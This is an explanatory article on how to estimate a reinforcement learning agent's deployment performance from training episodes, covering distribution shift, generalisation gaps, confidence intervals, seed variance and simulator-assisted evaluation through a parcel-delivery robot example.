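# Empirical and expected risk in reinforcement learning: estimating deployment performance from training episodes

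## What is estimated, and why training and deployment averages differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying things out and collecting rewards. Engineers usually train an agent in one setting, such as a simulator or a test site, and then deploy it in another. Someone has to estimate beforehand how well it will perform there, and the most readily available estimate is its average score during training. That average is calculated from a sample of the agent's behaviour, and it may be a poor forecast because the sample may come from a different population than the one of interest, the agent's behaviour in deployment.

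A robot that carries parcels across a town is always in some state, including its position, its battery charge, the people and kerbs around it, and how wet the pavement is. Its policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state (drive on, turn, wait), possibly with some randomness. An episode is one run from the depot to a delivery or a breakdown, with all its states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the expected return J(π) is the mean return over all the episodes that could happen. If the robot earns 1 for a parcel that arrives on time and nothing otherwise, the return is 1 or 0, so J(π) is the success rate.

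Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the probability of an episode by starting with the probability of the first state. For each step, he multiplies by the probability of the action under the policy and the probability of the next state and reward given the current state and action. Anyone with the robot's code can compute the policy's factors. The environment's factors are usually unknown, and they are the ones that change when the robot leaves the test site.

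The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode. When a task has no natural end, trainers multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting amounts to assuming that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), here 100 steps. Trainers often discount even when episodes do end. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, note that a discount is useful in the training objective but that people commonly set γ back to 1 to measure actual performance. A discounted training curve and a success rate are different quantities, so it helps to check which one a log contains before comparing results.

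The state distribution of π is how often the robot meets each state when it follows π in a given environment. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Performance is an average over states as well as over episodes. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) write a policy's total cost over T steps as T times its mean cost per step in the states it visits.

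### Empirical and expected risk

The vocabulary of risk comes from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. Suppose a classifier f looks at a photograph x of a parcel and predicts a label y, damaged or intact. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With n labelled photographs,

> empirical risk = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)
>
> expected risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

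where the expectation runs over all the photographs that the classifier could meet, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can compute the expected risk without knowing those probabilities, so the learner picks the f with the smallest empirical risk. That procedure is empirical risk minimisation.

For one fixed f and independent photographs, the two risks agree up to an error that shrinks like 1/√n, and the same holds for one fixed policy and independent episodes. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2019) gives the bound. If returns span a range c, the mean of n episodes lies within c√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the expected return with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 deliveries that score 0 or 1, and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. A learner that tries many candidates and keeps the best scorer selects partly for luck, so the bound for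 a fixed policy no longer applies. If it chose among a million policies, a guarantee for whichever one it picked would need ln(2,000,000/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), and the margin would grow to 0.094. Most policy classes used in practice are infinite, and for those Wang and colleagues use measures of how easily the class can fit noise.

The simplest loss for an agent is the negative of its return. Empirical risk is then minus the average return over the recorded episodes, and expected risk is minus the expected return in deployment. The robot succeeds in 95% of dry episodes and 60% of wet ones. Only 10% of its training episodes were wet, but 40% of its episodes will be wet in the town that has bought it.

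> training: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915
>
> deployment: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81

The robot drives exactly as well as before in either weather. The change in the mix of weather alone lowers the average by more than ten points and raises the failure rate from 8.5% to 19%.

One can also charge the agent for each action that falls short of the best one available. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the loss at each step as the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken, assuming optimal play afterwards, and add these losses up over the episode. Their expected risk averages the total over the state distribution in deployment, and their empirical risk averages it over T training episodes. Within a single environment this loss and the negative return differ only by a constant. The reason is an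 identity, for which *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives a proof:

> V_best(s₁) − V_π(s₁) = expected sum over steps h of [V_best(s_h) − Q_best(s_h, a_h)]

Here "best" refers to values under optimal play, and the expectation is over episodes of π itself. Suppose a perfect driver starting from the depot would complete the delivery with probability 0.97. The robot turns on to a busier street, from which perfect driving would succeed with probability 0.95, a shortfall of 0.02. It then takes a kerb too fast, which lowers that probability to 0.90, a shortfall of 0.05. If the robot makes no more mistakes, it succeeds with probability 0.90, and the total loss of 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07 is the sum of the two shortfalls.

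The constant differs between environments, so the choice of loss affects the comparison between training and deployment. If perfect driving would succeed in 97% of dry episodes and 70% of wet ones, the robot's average shortfall is 0.028 in training and 0.052 in deployment. The shortfall rises by 0.024, while the success rate drops by 0.105. The remaining 0.081 comes from the extra difficulty of wet streets, which would lower even a perfect driver's success rate by the same amount. A researcher who compares training methods may well prefer the shortfall. The town wants to know how many parcels arrive, and it can count them, whereas calculating the shortfall requires optimal values that people can seldom compute outside small problems.

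### The policy changes its own data

An agent's episodes depend on its policy, whereas photographs of parcels do not depend on the classifier that sorts them. Wang and colleagues write that in supervised learning the sample distribution is fixed and the loss varies with the choice of predictor, but in reinforcement learning the reward function is fixed and the sample distribution varies with the choice of policy. For example, a robot that learns to cut through the park will meet dogs and gravel there and stop producing data about the high street.

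Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings, shows how much damage this can do to an estimate. Take a learner that errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visited. One might expect Tε mistakes over T steps. Ross and colleagues explain that the number can reach the order of T²ε, because a single mistake may put the learner in a state that no recording contains, and there its error rate could be anything. They quote an example from Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time has only its own previous guess to go on. The expected number of mistakes is

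> T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε)

which for ε = 0.01 and T = 100 comes to about 29. The error rate on the training distribution would have suggested 1.

Quadratic growth is the worst case. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε if ε is measured in the states the learner visits and one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over straight afterwards. u is small when mistakes are easy to undo, as when a robot takes a wrong turning and can turn round, but it can be large when they are not, as when the robot drives into a canal. In either case, an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which policy's states it averages over.

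### Four differences that add up to the gap

A training record mixes several of these problems, and it helps to take them apart. Training often runs on a fixed set S of environments, for example 200 combinations of route and weather that the engineers drew from a much larger supply. Write J_S(π) for the expected return of π on that set, J_train(π) for its expected return over the full training distribution, and J_dep(π) for its expected return in deployment. The policy keeps changing as the robot learns, so let π_t be the policy of episode t and π the final one. Then J_dep(π) minus the recorded average equals

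> [J_dep(π) − J_train(π)], the changed environment,
>
> \+ [J_train(π) − J_S(π)], the fit to a finite set,
>
> \+ [J_S(π) − the average of J_S(π_t)], the earlier policies,
>
> \+ [the average of J_S(π_t) − the recorded average], the sampling error.

The equation is exact and needs no assumptions, because every intermediate quantity is added once and subtracted once. For the robot, suppose the final policy succeeds in 93.5% of episodes on the 200 training environments, the policies during training averaged 80%, and 80.6% of the 4,000 logged episodes succeeded.

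| Difference | For the robot | Evidence that can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed environment | 0.810 − 0.915 = −0.105 | Deployment episodes, or knowledge of how conditions there differ |
| Fit to a finite set | 0.915 − 0.935 = −0.020 | New environments from the training distribution |
| Earlier policies | 0.935 − 0.800 = +0.135 | Episodes of the final policy |
| Sampling error | 0.800 − 0.806 = −0.006 | More episodes |
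| Total | +0.004 | |

The recorded average is within half a point of the true value only by luck, because the robot's poor early performance offsets the advantage of dry weather and familiar routes. If the engineers had kept running the finished policy on the same 200 environments, the recorded average would have risen towards 0.935 and become a worse forecast with every episode.

A longer log by itself reduces only the sampling error, which has a standard error of about 0.006 with 4,000 episodes scored as success or failure. The episodes are not strictly independent, since each policy depends on what happened earlier, although Qian and colleagues assume independence in their theory. This dependence does little harm here. As long as the trainer draws each environment from S afresh, an episode's deviation from J_S(π_t) averages zero whatever came before it. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality,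 which Ross and colleagues use for their finite-sample results, covers such sequences.

Training and deployment averages differ partly because of how returns are recorded, which researchers overlook surprisingly often. Many training programs log a running mean of recent returns, which covers several versions of the policy and describes no single one, as Keshari (2026) points out in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* Keshari audited twelve codebases that use ProcGen, a suite of video games that generates levels from numbered seeds. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, and six of those eleven report running means as their test results. Keshari did not measure how much those means differ from the score of a fixed policy, so the size of the error in those codebases is unknown.

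Even the last version of the policy in the log may differ from the deployed one. During training, an agent commonly samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, but engineers may deploy it with a rule that always takes the most probable action. In the ProcGen game miner, Keshari found that the same trained networks scored 5.93 on held-out levels when actions were sampled and 0.60 when the most probable action was always taken. Pressing buttons at random scored 1.17. Removing the third difference therefore requires freezing the policy together with its rule for picking actions, and running the two together.

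More episodes on the same environments cannot reveal how closely a policy has fitted that finite set. Irpan and Song define the generalisation gap as the expected value of J_S(π) − J_train(π), which is this second difference with its sign reversed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard ProcGen protocol, which is to train on 200 levels and test on the full distribution. In Keshari's results for the game heist, the gap grew because longer training raised the return on training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but did not change the return on held-out levels. Kirk and colleagues warn that a small gap does not prove that a policy is good, since a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

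For language models, the second difference may be close to zero. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares models trained with reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions with models trained directly on its test questions, and finds almost the same test accuracy. If so, a held-out split of the same benchmark would add little information, and any problems in deployment would come from the changed environment.

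The boundaries between these differences are partly a matter of convention. Irpan and Song observe that a random seed can count as a separate environment or as noise within one environment, so the same error can be classed as finite-set error or sampling error. Wang and colleagues divide the gap into only two parts, "intrinsic" and "external", and count the finite levels of the game CoinRun as mostly external, alongside changes in dynamics. The choice of convention does not change the total gap, but it can change the size of each part, so it helps to check what a published figure for one part includes.

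Training data alone give less information about a changed environment than about the other differences between training and deployment. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, scored high on simulated movement tasks but significantly lower once the dynamics differed slightly. When the tasks differ substantially, the gap between training and deployment performance can be as large as the full range of rewards, according to *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026). Adding training environments helps only if they resemble the target. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the error by a sum in which one term falls as training tasks are added, while another, for the mismatch between training and target,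 is zero only when the two match. The generalisation bounds for language models in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) do not cover environments whose behaviour changes between training and deployment. They do extend to a new distribution of tasks, but only if labelled examples from it are available.

The engineers need some information about the deployment town. If they know that 40% of its episodes will be wet, they can give the wet episodes in their log more weight. If they know only how much conditions can differ from those in training, they may be able to bound the drop in performance.

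### A log without wet episodes

Both routes depend on what the log contains. Suppose the robot trained in a drought and its log has no wet episodes. This is a failure of coverage, the degree to which the data include the states and actions that the policy will meet. The dry episodes still determine the dry part of the forecast, 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The wet part is 0.4 times an unknown success rate between 0 and 1, so from the data alone, deployment success could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.97. More dry episodes would not narrow that range.

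Narrowing the forecast range requires information from outside the log. An engineer who is sure that rain never helps can cap the wet success rate at 0.95, which lowers the upper end of the range to 0.95 and leaves the lower end unchanged. Stronger assumptions would narrow it further, but they can't be tested with the log. Kirk and colleagues, who discuss self-driving cars that can train only in certain cities or weather, note that it is easy to construct cases in which generalisation to new conditions is impossible without knowledge of those conditions. A few wet trials are more useful than the assumptions. If the engineers hose down a street and the robot completes 30 of 50 deliveries on it, an ordinary 95% interval for the wet success rate runs from about 0.46 to 0.74, and the forecast for the town narrows to roughly 0.76 to 0.86, provided that a hosed street is enough like a rainy one.

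## Measuring a finished policy on fresh episodes, with and without a simulator

A town considering buying the robot can first let the engineers test it on the town's streets. They freeze the policy and its rule for picking actions, run it on fresh episodes drawn from the deployment distribution, and average the returns. This average differs from the policy's expected return in deployment only by sampling error, because the episodes come from the deployment environment, were not used in training, and were all generated by the finished policy.

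Most of the difficulty is in choosing the test deliveries. The engineers should pick them at random from the town's real orders, over a period long enough to include the usual proportion of rain. They should also choose the policy beforehand, because if they used the same episodes to pick the best of several checkpoints, its score would partly reflect luck.

A test that always starts from one state measures performance from that state, however often testers repeat it, so the starting conditions have to vary as much as they will in use. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) wrote a script that replays the clicks and keystrokes from one successful run of a leading model on each task, without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that always begin from the same state, the script completed 71.1% of tasks and the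 model 70.6%. On their own benchmark DigiWorld, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen of 15 phone apps, the script completed 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

### How many episodes

The earlier error margin for a fixed policy comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For returns between 0 and 1, a margin of ε requires this many independent episodes:

> n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, a margin of ±0.05 requires about 740 episodes, and a margin of ±0.01 requires about 18,400. If the robot makes 40 test deliveries a day, the first test takes less than three weeks and the second takes well over a year.

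The formula allows for the worst case, in which half the episodes fail. If the robot succeeds about 80% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives ±0.05 with roughly 250 episodes. The success rate isn't known beforehand, but an interval based on the binomial distribution is automatically narrower when the rate is high or low. The exact binomial interval contains every success rate for which the probability of getting at least as many successes as observed, and the probability of getting at most as many, are both at least 2.5%. For 20 successes in 25 trials it runs from 0.59 to 0.93, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.53 to 1. Even the exact interval is wide for a purchasing decision, and hardware tests are often this small. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of trials at 20 to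 40.

Many papers use a simpler nominal 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate over n trials. It has zero width when every trial succeeds or every trial fails. In simulations that D'Oro and colleagues modelled on their phone tasks, with three attempts at each task, this interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time. The Wilson interval, which shifts the estimate towards one half and always has a width above zero, contained it close to 95% of the time. For the robot's 20 successes in 25 trials, the Wilson interval is 0.61 to 0.91.

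Graded returns, such as a score for how promptly each parcel arrives, can vary much less than successes and failures do. Hoeffding's inequality ignores this. An interval due to Maurer and Pontil uses the sample standard deviation s:

> mean ± [ s√(2 ln(4/δ)/n) + 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1)) ]

With s = 0.1 and 1,000 episodes, the newer interval has a margin of 0.020, compared with 0.043 for Hoeffding's. With 100 episodes the two margins are about equal. With 25, the second term makes the newer interval much wider, with a margin of 0.49 compared with 0.27.

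*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) introduces a method that also adapts to low variance but gives a narrower interval when episodes are few. To test whether the true mean could be m, a statistician starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each return in turn. A return z multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(z − m), where λ is the size of the bet, fixed before z is known. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the stake has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The interval therefore excludes every m for which the stake reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ = 0.05.

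In the example of the 25 deliveries, testing m = 0.5 with λ = 1 multiplies the stake by 1.5 after a success and by 0.5 after a failure, so 20 successes and 5 failures turn 1 into 104. A full interval splits the stake between bets that the mean is higher than m and bets that it is lower. Half of 104 is still above the threshold of 20, so the interval excludes 0.5. At m = 0.7 with λ = 0.5, the factors are 1.15 and 0.65. The stake can't pass 17 whatever the order of the results, so those bets don't exclude 0.7.

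The resulting interval has no closed formula, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes, so a computer has to try a grid of values of m. One version of the method stays valid whenever the engineers choose to stop, whereas an ordinary interval would lose its guarantee if they checked the results after each delivery and stopped when it suited them.

### Episodes that share an environment

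All these intervals assume independent episodes. Suppose the engineers make their 740 deliveries as 20 runs on each of 37 routes. Two deliveries on the same route meet the same kerbs and crossings, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If one return has variance σ² and two returns on the same route have correlation ρ, the sum of m returns on a route has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The variance of the overall average is then larger than for independent episodes by the factor

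> 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 740 deliveries count for about as much as 255 independent ones. More runs on the same 37 routes can't raise that number above 37/0.1 = 370. One delivery on each of 740 routes would have counted as 740 independent deliveries, so repeating routes makes sense only when setting up a new environment takes much more time or money than rerunning an old one.

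Clustered standard errors don't require knowing ρ in advance, because they estimate the dependence from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for language-model tests that include several questions about the same passage. If the answers within a group always agree, each group counts as a single observation, and if they are unrelated, the result is the ordinary standard error.

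Episodes can depend on each other at several levels. In DigiWorld, apps contain task templates, each template comes in many configurations, and a model attempts each configuration several times. About 68% of configurations had a success rate of 0% and about 32% had 100%, so a second attempt at the same configuration adds very little information. D'Oro and colleagues tested intervals based on the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded data many times and measures how much the average varies. When they resampled only the attempts, their 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding task templates brought it to 95%. They treated the 15 apps as a fixed list and did not resample them, so even the best of these intervals does not extend to other apps.

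### One trained policy or a training method

An interval from test episodes concerns one trained network, and a town that buys that network needs nothing more. A claim that one training method beats another is about all the networks that each method might produce. Training involves chance in the initial weights and the exploratory actions, for example, and researchers repeat it with different seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator. With k seeds and n test episodes for each, the average has variance

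> σ_seed²/k + σ_episode²/(kn)

Seeds cause the same clustering problem as routes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.05. At that value and a success rate near 0.8, five seeds with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 0.023. Running ten times as many episodes per seed would lower it only to 0.022. Fifty seeds with 100 episodes each would lower it to 0.009, using the same 5,000 test episodes in total as the first design but ten times as much training.

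Detecting a true difference Δ between two methods at 5% significance and 80% power takes about 2σ_seed²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ² seeds per method. *What Broke & Why* calculates 16 seeds per method for a gain of five percentage points, 44 for three and about 99 for two.

Published comparisons rarely come near such numbers. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 training runs were usual, and that 5 or fewer had been common since DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and concluded that reliable median scores on these games require 50 to 100 runs. They recommend averaging the middle half of the scores instead, which requires fewer runs. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, reports that reliably identifying the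 best algorithm may take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and environment.

Papers from 2026 seem to use about as many training runs as earlier ones for small networks, and fewer for large ones. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 seeds as standard, and *CIG* (2026), on exploration methods, uses 5. For language-model agents, *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) uses a single training run for each main result and two seeds for some additional experiments. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) did not repeat its full training runs because of the cost, and calls this common for large-scale agent training. These are individual papers, not a 
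survey like that of Agarwal and colleagues, but the pattern is plausible because large training runs are expensive.

A few seeds can also produce similar scores by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on eight tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the margin of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

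Readers should check what an error bar covers. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) trained with eight seeds and states that its intervals are over episodes, not seeds, so they don't show how a ninth run would perform. Even an interval over seeds measures only uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks as researchers add runs, although the runs still vary as much. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and another common algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and the band of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach the failed runs.

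Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of training runs, as a share of the possible score. In one of their comparisons, the range for PPO averaged 29% across the tasks that all four algorithms could learn. Their main measure averages returns over all of training, so a run can score low because it learned slowly or because its final policy was poor. But the range was no smaller, at 33%, when they counted only the last 100,000 steps. A supplier who retrains the robot for each town therefore exposes every buyer to this variation. The results of the engineers' 740 deliveries apply only to the network that made them, so a retrained network needs its own test.

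### Correcting simulated episodes with a few real ones

A simulator can run thousands of deliveries overnight, but its average may be wrong by an unknown amount. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a general way to combine a large set of cheap predictions with a small set of true measurements. The engineers draw n + N situations at random from the deployment distribution and simulate all of them. In n of them they also run the real robot. If y is the real score and f the simulated one, the estimate is

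> (mean of f over the N simulated-only trials) + (mean of y − f over the n paired trials)

The second term, called the rectifier, measures how much the simulator errs on average. On average the two simulated parts cancel and the real success rate is left, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is. Its variance is

> σ_f²/N + σ_(y−f)²/n

Running more simulations shrinks the first part towards zero. The second part depends on how much the difference between real and simulated results varies from trial to trial, and only more real trials can shrink it.

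Suppose the real robot succeeds in 80% of deliveries, and the simulator disagrees with reality in 10% of trials. In 8% of trials the simulated robot succeeds and the real one fails, and in 2% the reverse happens. The simulator's success rate is then 86%, and the rectifier averages −0.06, which brings the estimate back to 80%. The variance of the difference between real and simulated outcomes is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.096, while the variance of real outcomes is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With 100 paired trials and 10,000 further simulations, the standard error is 0.031, against 0.040 for the 100 real trials alone. Without the simulator, the engineers would need 164 real trials to get the same standard error.

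Now suppose the robot succeeds in 95% of deliveries, with the same 10% of disagreements split 8 to 2 in the opposite direction. The variance of the difference is still 0.096, but the variance of the real scores is only 0.0475. The correction is noisier than the real scores, so the combined estimate needs about twice as many real trials as plain averaging. In this plain form, the method therefore makes the estimate worse for a very good policy, even though a simulator with the same 90% accuracy improves it for a mediocre one.

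*PPI++* (2023) removes most of that danger by multiplying every simulated score by a factor λ chosen from the data. Setting λ = 0 ignores the simulator, and λ = 1 gives the plain method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the idea to grading machine-generated text, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. With the best λ and unlimited simulation, the variance is σ_y²(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between real and simulated scores across paired trials, so the share of real trials saved is r². In the first example r is 0.66 and the saving could reach 44%, but a simulator with r = 0.3 would save only 9%.

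### SureSim

In October 2025, Badithela and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm under the name SureSim. They wanted to know a policy's mean score over many kinds of object, and they collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and placed it in a physics simulator with copies of the arm, cameras, table and background.

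Each pair matched a real trial with a simulated one that had the same object, starting position and random seed. Small errors in placing an object can change the outcome of a grasp, so the simulated score was an average over 20 positions within a two-centimetre square around the real one. The extra simulations used more than 2,100 objects from a public library.

They tested two policies. The first was a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot model, fine-tuned on 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a complete placement, with partial credit in between. For the diffusion policy, each real measurement was the average of five trials with an object. For π0, each covered a single combination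 of object and starting position.

SureSim computes a betting-based confidence interval for the combined estimate, so its guarantee holds for small samples. The main baseline computed the same kind of interval from the real scores alone. The experimenters drew 60 paired measurements from their collected data 100 times and calculated 90% intervals each time. To estimate how many fewer real measurements SureSim needs, they added real measurements to the baseline until its interval became narrower than SureSim's.

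| Policy and test | Correlation r | Mean real score | Variance of real score | Variance of difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the average interval from 0.187 to 0.160. The ratio of the two variances suggests that unlimited simulation would give a saving of nearly half. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the guarantee for small samples, which requires the betting method to allow for rare and very large corrected values.

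The failed case used the same policy and simulator as before and only left out the hardest starting position. Without it, π0 scored 0.983 in reality. The simulator could not predict the few remaining failures, and the difference between paired real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores did, so more simulation didn't help. Both variances are easy to compute from a pilot batch of pairs, which would reveal the problem before anyone runs thousands of simulations.

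The savings depend on the paired and extra objects coming from the same distribution, an assumption that the hardware experiments could not fully meet. With four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. Correcting the library average by the difference between real and simulated scores on the paired objects gives 0.772 + (0.825 − 0.820) = 0.777, almost five points below the real trials' mean of 0.825. If the library objects are harder to pick up, the estimate has moved towards a different population. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and call for large collections of real objects with matching models.

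SureSim's intervals reached their nominal coverage in tests where the true mean could be known, using artificial data or one simulator setting in place of reality. A rival method, which estimates its weight on the simulator from the same few pairs, fell short of its nominal coverage in some tests as simulations were added. Choosing λ from a small sample carries a similar risk unless the interval accounts for that choice.

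Later comparisons show that SureSim depends heavily on having many simulated runs. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) tested it with 30 pairs and only 20 extra simulated runs, and found a rival betting method stronger. With 3,200 extra runs, SureSim beat plain averaging more often than not and matched the rival. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out that the ideal simulator for SureSim has a constant error. For example, if a simulator's graded scores were always exactly 0.2 too high, a single pair would reveal the error.

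### Good rankings with wrong success rates

Much recent work replaces the physics simulator with a world model, a network that generates video of what would follow from the robot's actions. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. Developers commonly validate these systems by comparing simulated and real success rates across several policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between the two as its main measure, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) prioritizes preserving the order of the policies over matching their absolute success rates.

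The correlations are often high. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which builds its simulator from scans of real scenes, reports none below 0.897. The world model in *PlayWorld* (2026) reached 0.877, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies over 90 matched sessions each. With only six policies, an ordinary 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. That study's world model also received the actions the policy had produced in each session, so the policy never had to react to generated video.

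A simulator can inflate every score along the same upward-sloping line without changing the correlation between simulated and real success rates. For example, four policies might have real success rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and simulated rates of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. The correlation is 1 and the simulator ranks the policies correctly, yet it overstates success by 0.20 on average and gives the worst policy nearly three times its true rate. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on surgical robots, reports this average error separately as the mean bias error, which is more useful than the correlation to a town that has to budget for lost parcels.

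Real systems show the same pattern. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), additional training improved both the correlation and the ranking of three policies, but the tasks remained easier in the world model than in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares world models over 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. For the baselines, the line of best fit was 0.919 times the true success rate plus 0.087, so true rates of 10% and 90% would correspond to scores of about 18% and 91%. Weak policies scored too high because the baselines generated videos of completed tasks after failed grasps. DreamTrue's own model cut the mean absolute error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the paper's "true" rates came from a physics simulator, not hardware. World models can also underestimate success. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), Ctrl-World does so because of errors in contact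 and motion.

The correlation also depends on which policies are compared. If a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.08, the correlation will be about 0.95 across policies whose real success rates have a standard deviation of 0.25, but only about 0.53 across similar policies with a standard deviation of 0.05. A correlation measured on a mixed group therefore overstates how well the simulator can distinguish the near-equal policies that engineers choose between late in development.

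Prediction-powered inference depends on agreement between real and simulated outcomes in single trials, which can be much weaker than agreement between their averages. The best simulator in *WorldLine* (2026) predicted the success or failure of individual runs with 74% accuracy. If its errors are split equally between false successes and false failures, the difference between real and predicted outcomes has a variance of 0.26. The outcome of a real trial has a variance of at most 0.25, so the plain method would do worse than real trials alone. With the best λ, and a policy that succeeds half the time, the simulator could still reduce the number of real trials needed by up to 23%.

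Engineers could try to correct for a simulator's bias by fitting a line to the simulated and real success rates of policies they have already tested. In the example of the four policies, the real rate is twice the simulated rate minus 0.9, so a simulated 0.80 would translate into 0.70. That conversion doubles any error in the simulated rate, and a new policy may not lie on the line. If the simulator tends to turn near misses into successes, it will inflate the success rate of a policy that often just misses more than that of one that never reaches the object. Paired trials of the new policy would measure the simulator's bias for that policy.

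## What a training record can and cannot show

Test deliveries in the town take weeks, but the engineers already have a record of 4,000 training episodes before they begin. The record's average, 0.806, was close to the robot's true success rate in deployment only because several errors cancelled out. The record can still be useful to someone who knows which policies it describes, how the trainer scored the episodes, and how often each environment appeared.

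### Which policies the average describes

If the trainer fixes each policy before drawing the environment and starting state of its episode, the log's average over T episodes is an unbiased estimate of

> (1/T) Σ J_S(π_t)

which is the mean performance of all the policies that the robot had during training, on the training environments. The last policy contributes one term out of T.

Suppose the robot's success rate rises in a straight line from 0.395 to 0.935 over the first 2,000 episodes and then stays level. The average over all 4,000 episodes is 0.80. To estimate the latest policy's success rate, engineers can average only the most recent W episodes, but while the rate is climbing by 0.00027 per episode, that average lags by about 0.00027 × W/2. At episode 2,000, a window of 500 episodes gives 0.87 on average, with a standard error of 0.015, and a window of 100 gives 0.92, with a standard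 error of 0.027. By episode 2,500, the longer window no longer lags, so it gives the better estimate. If performance collapses late in training, the running mean instead overestimates the success rate of the policy that the engineers are about to deploy.

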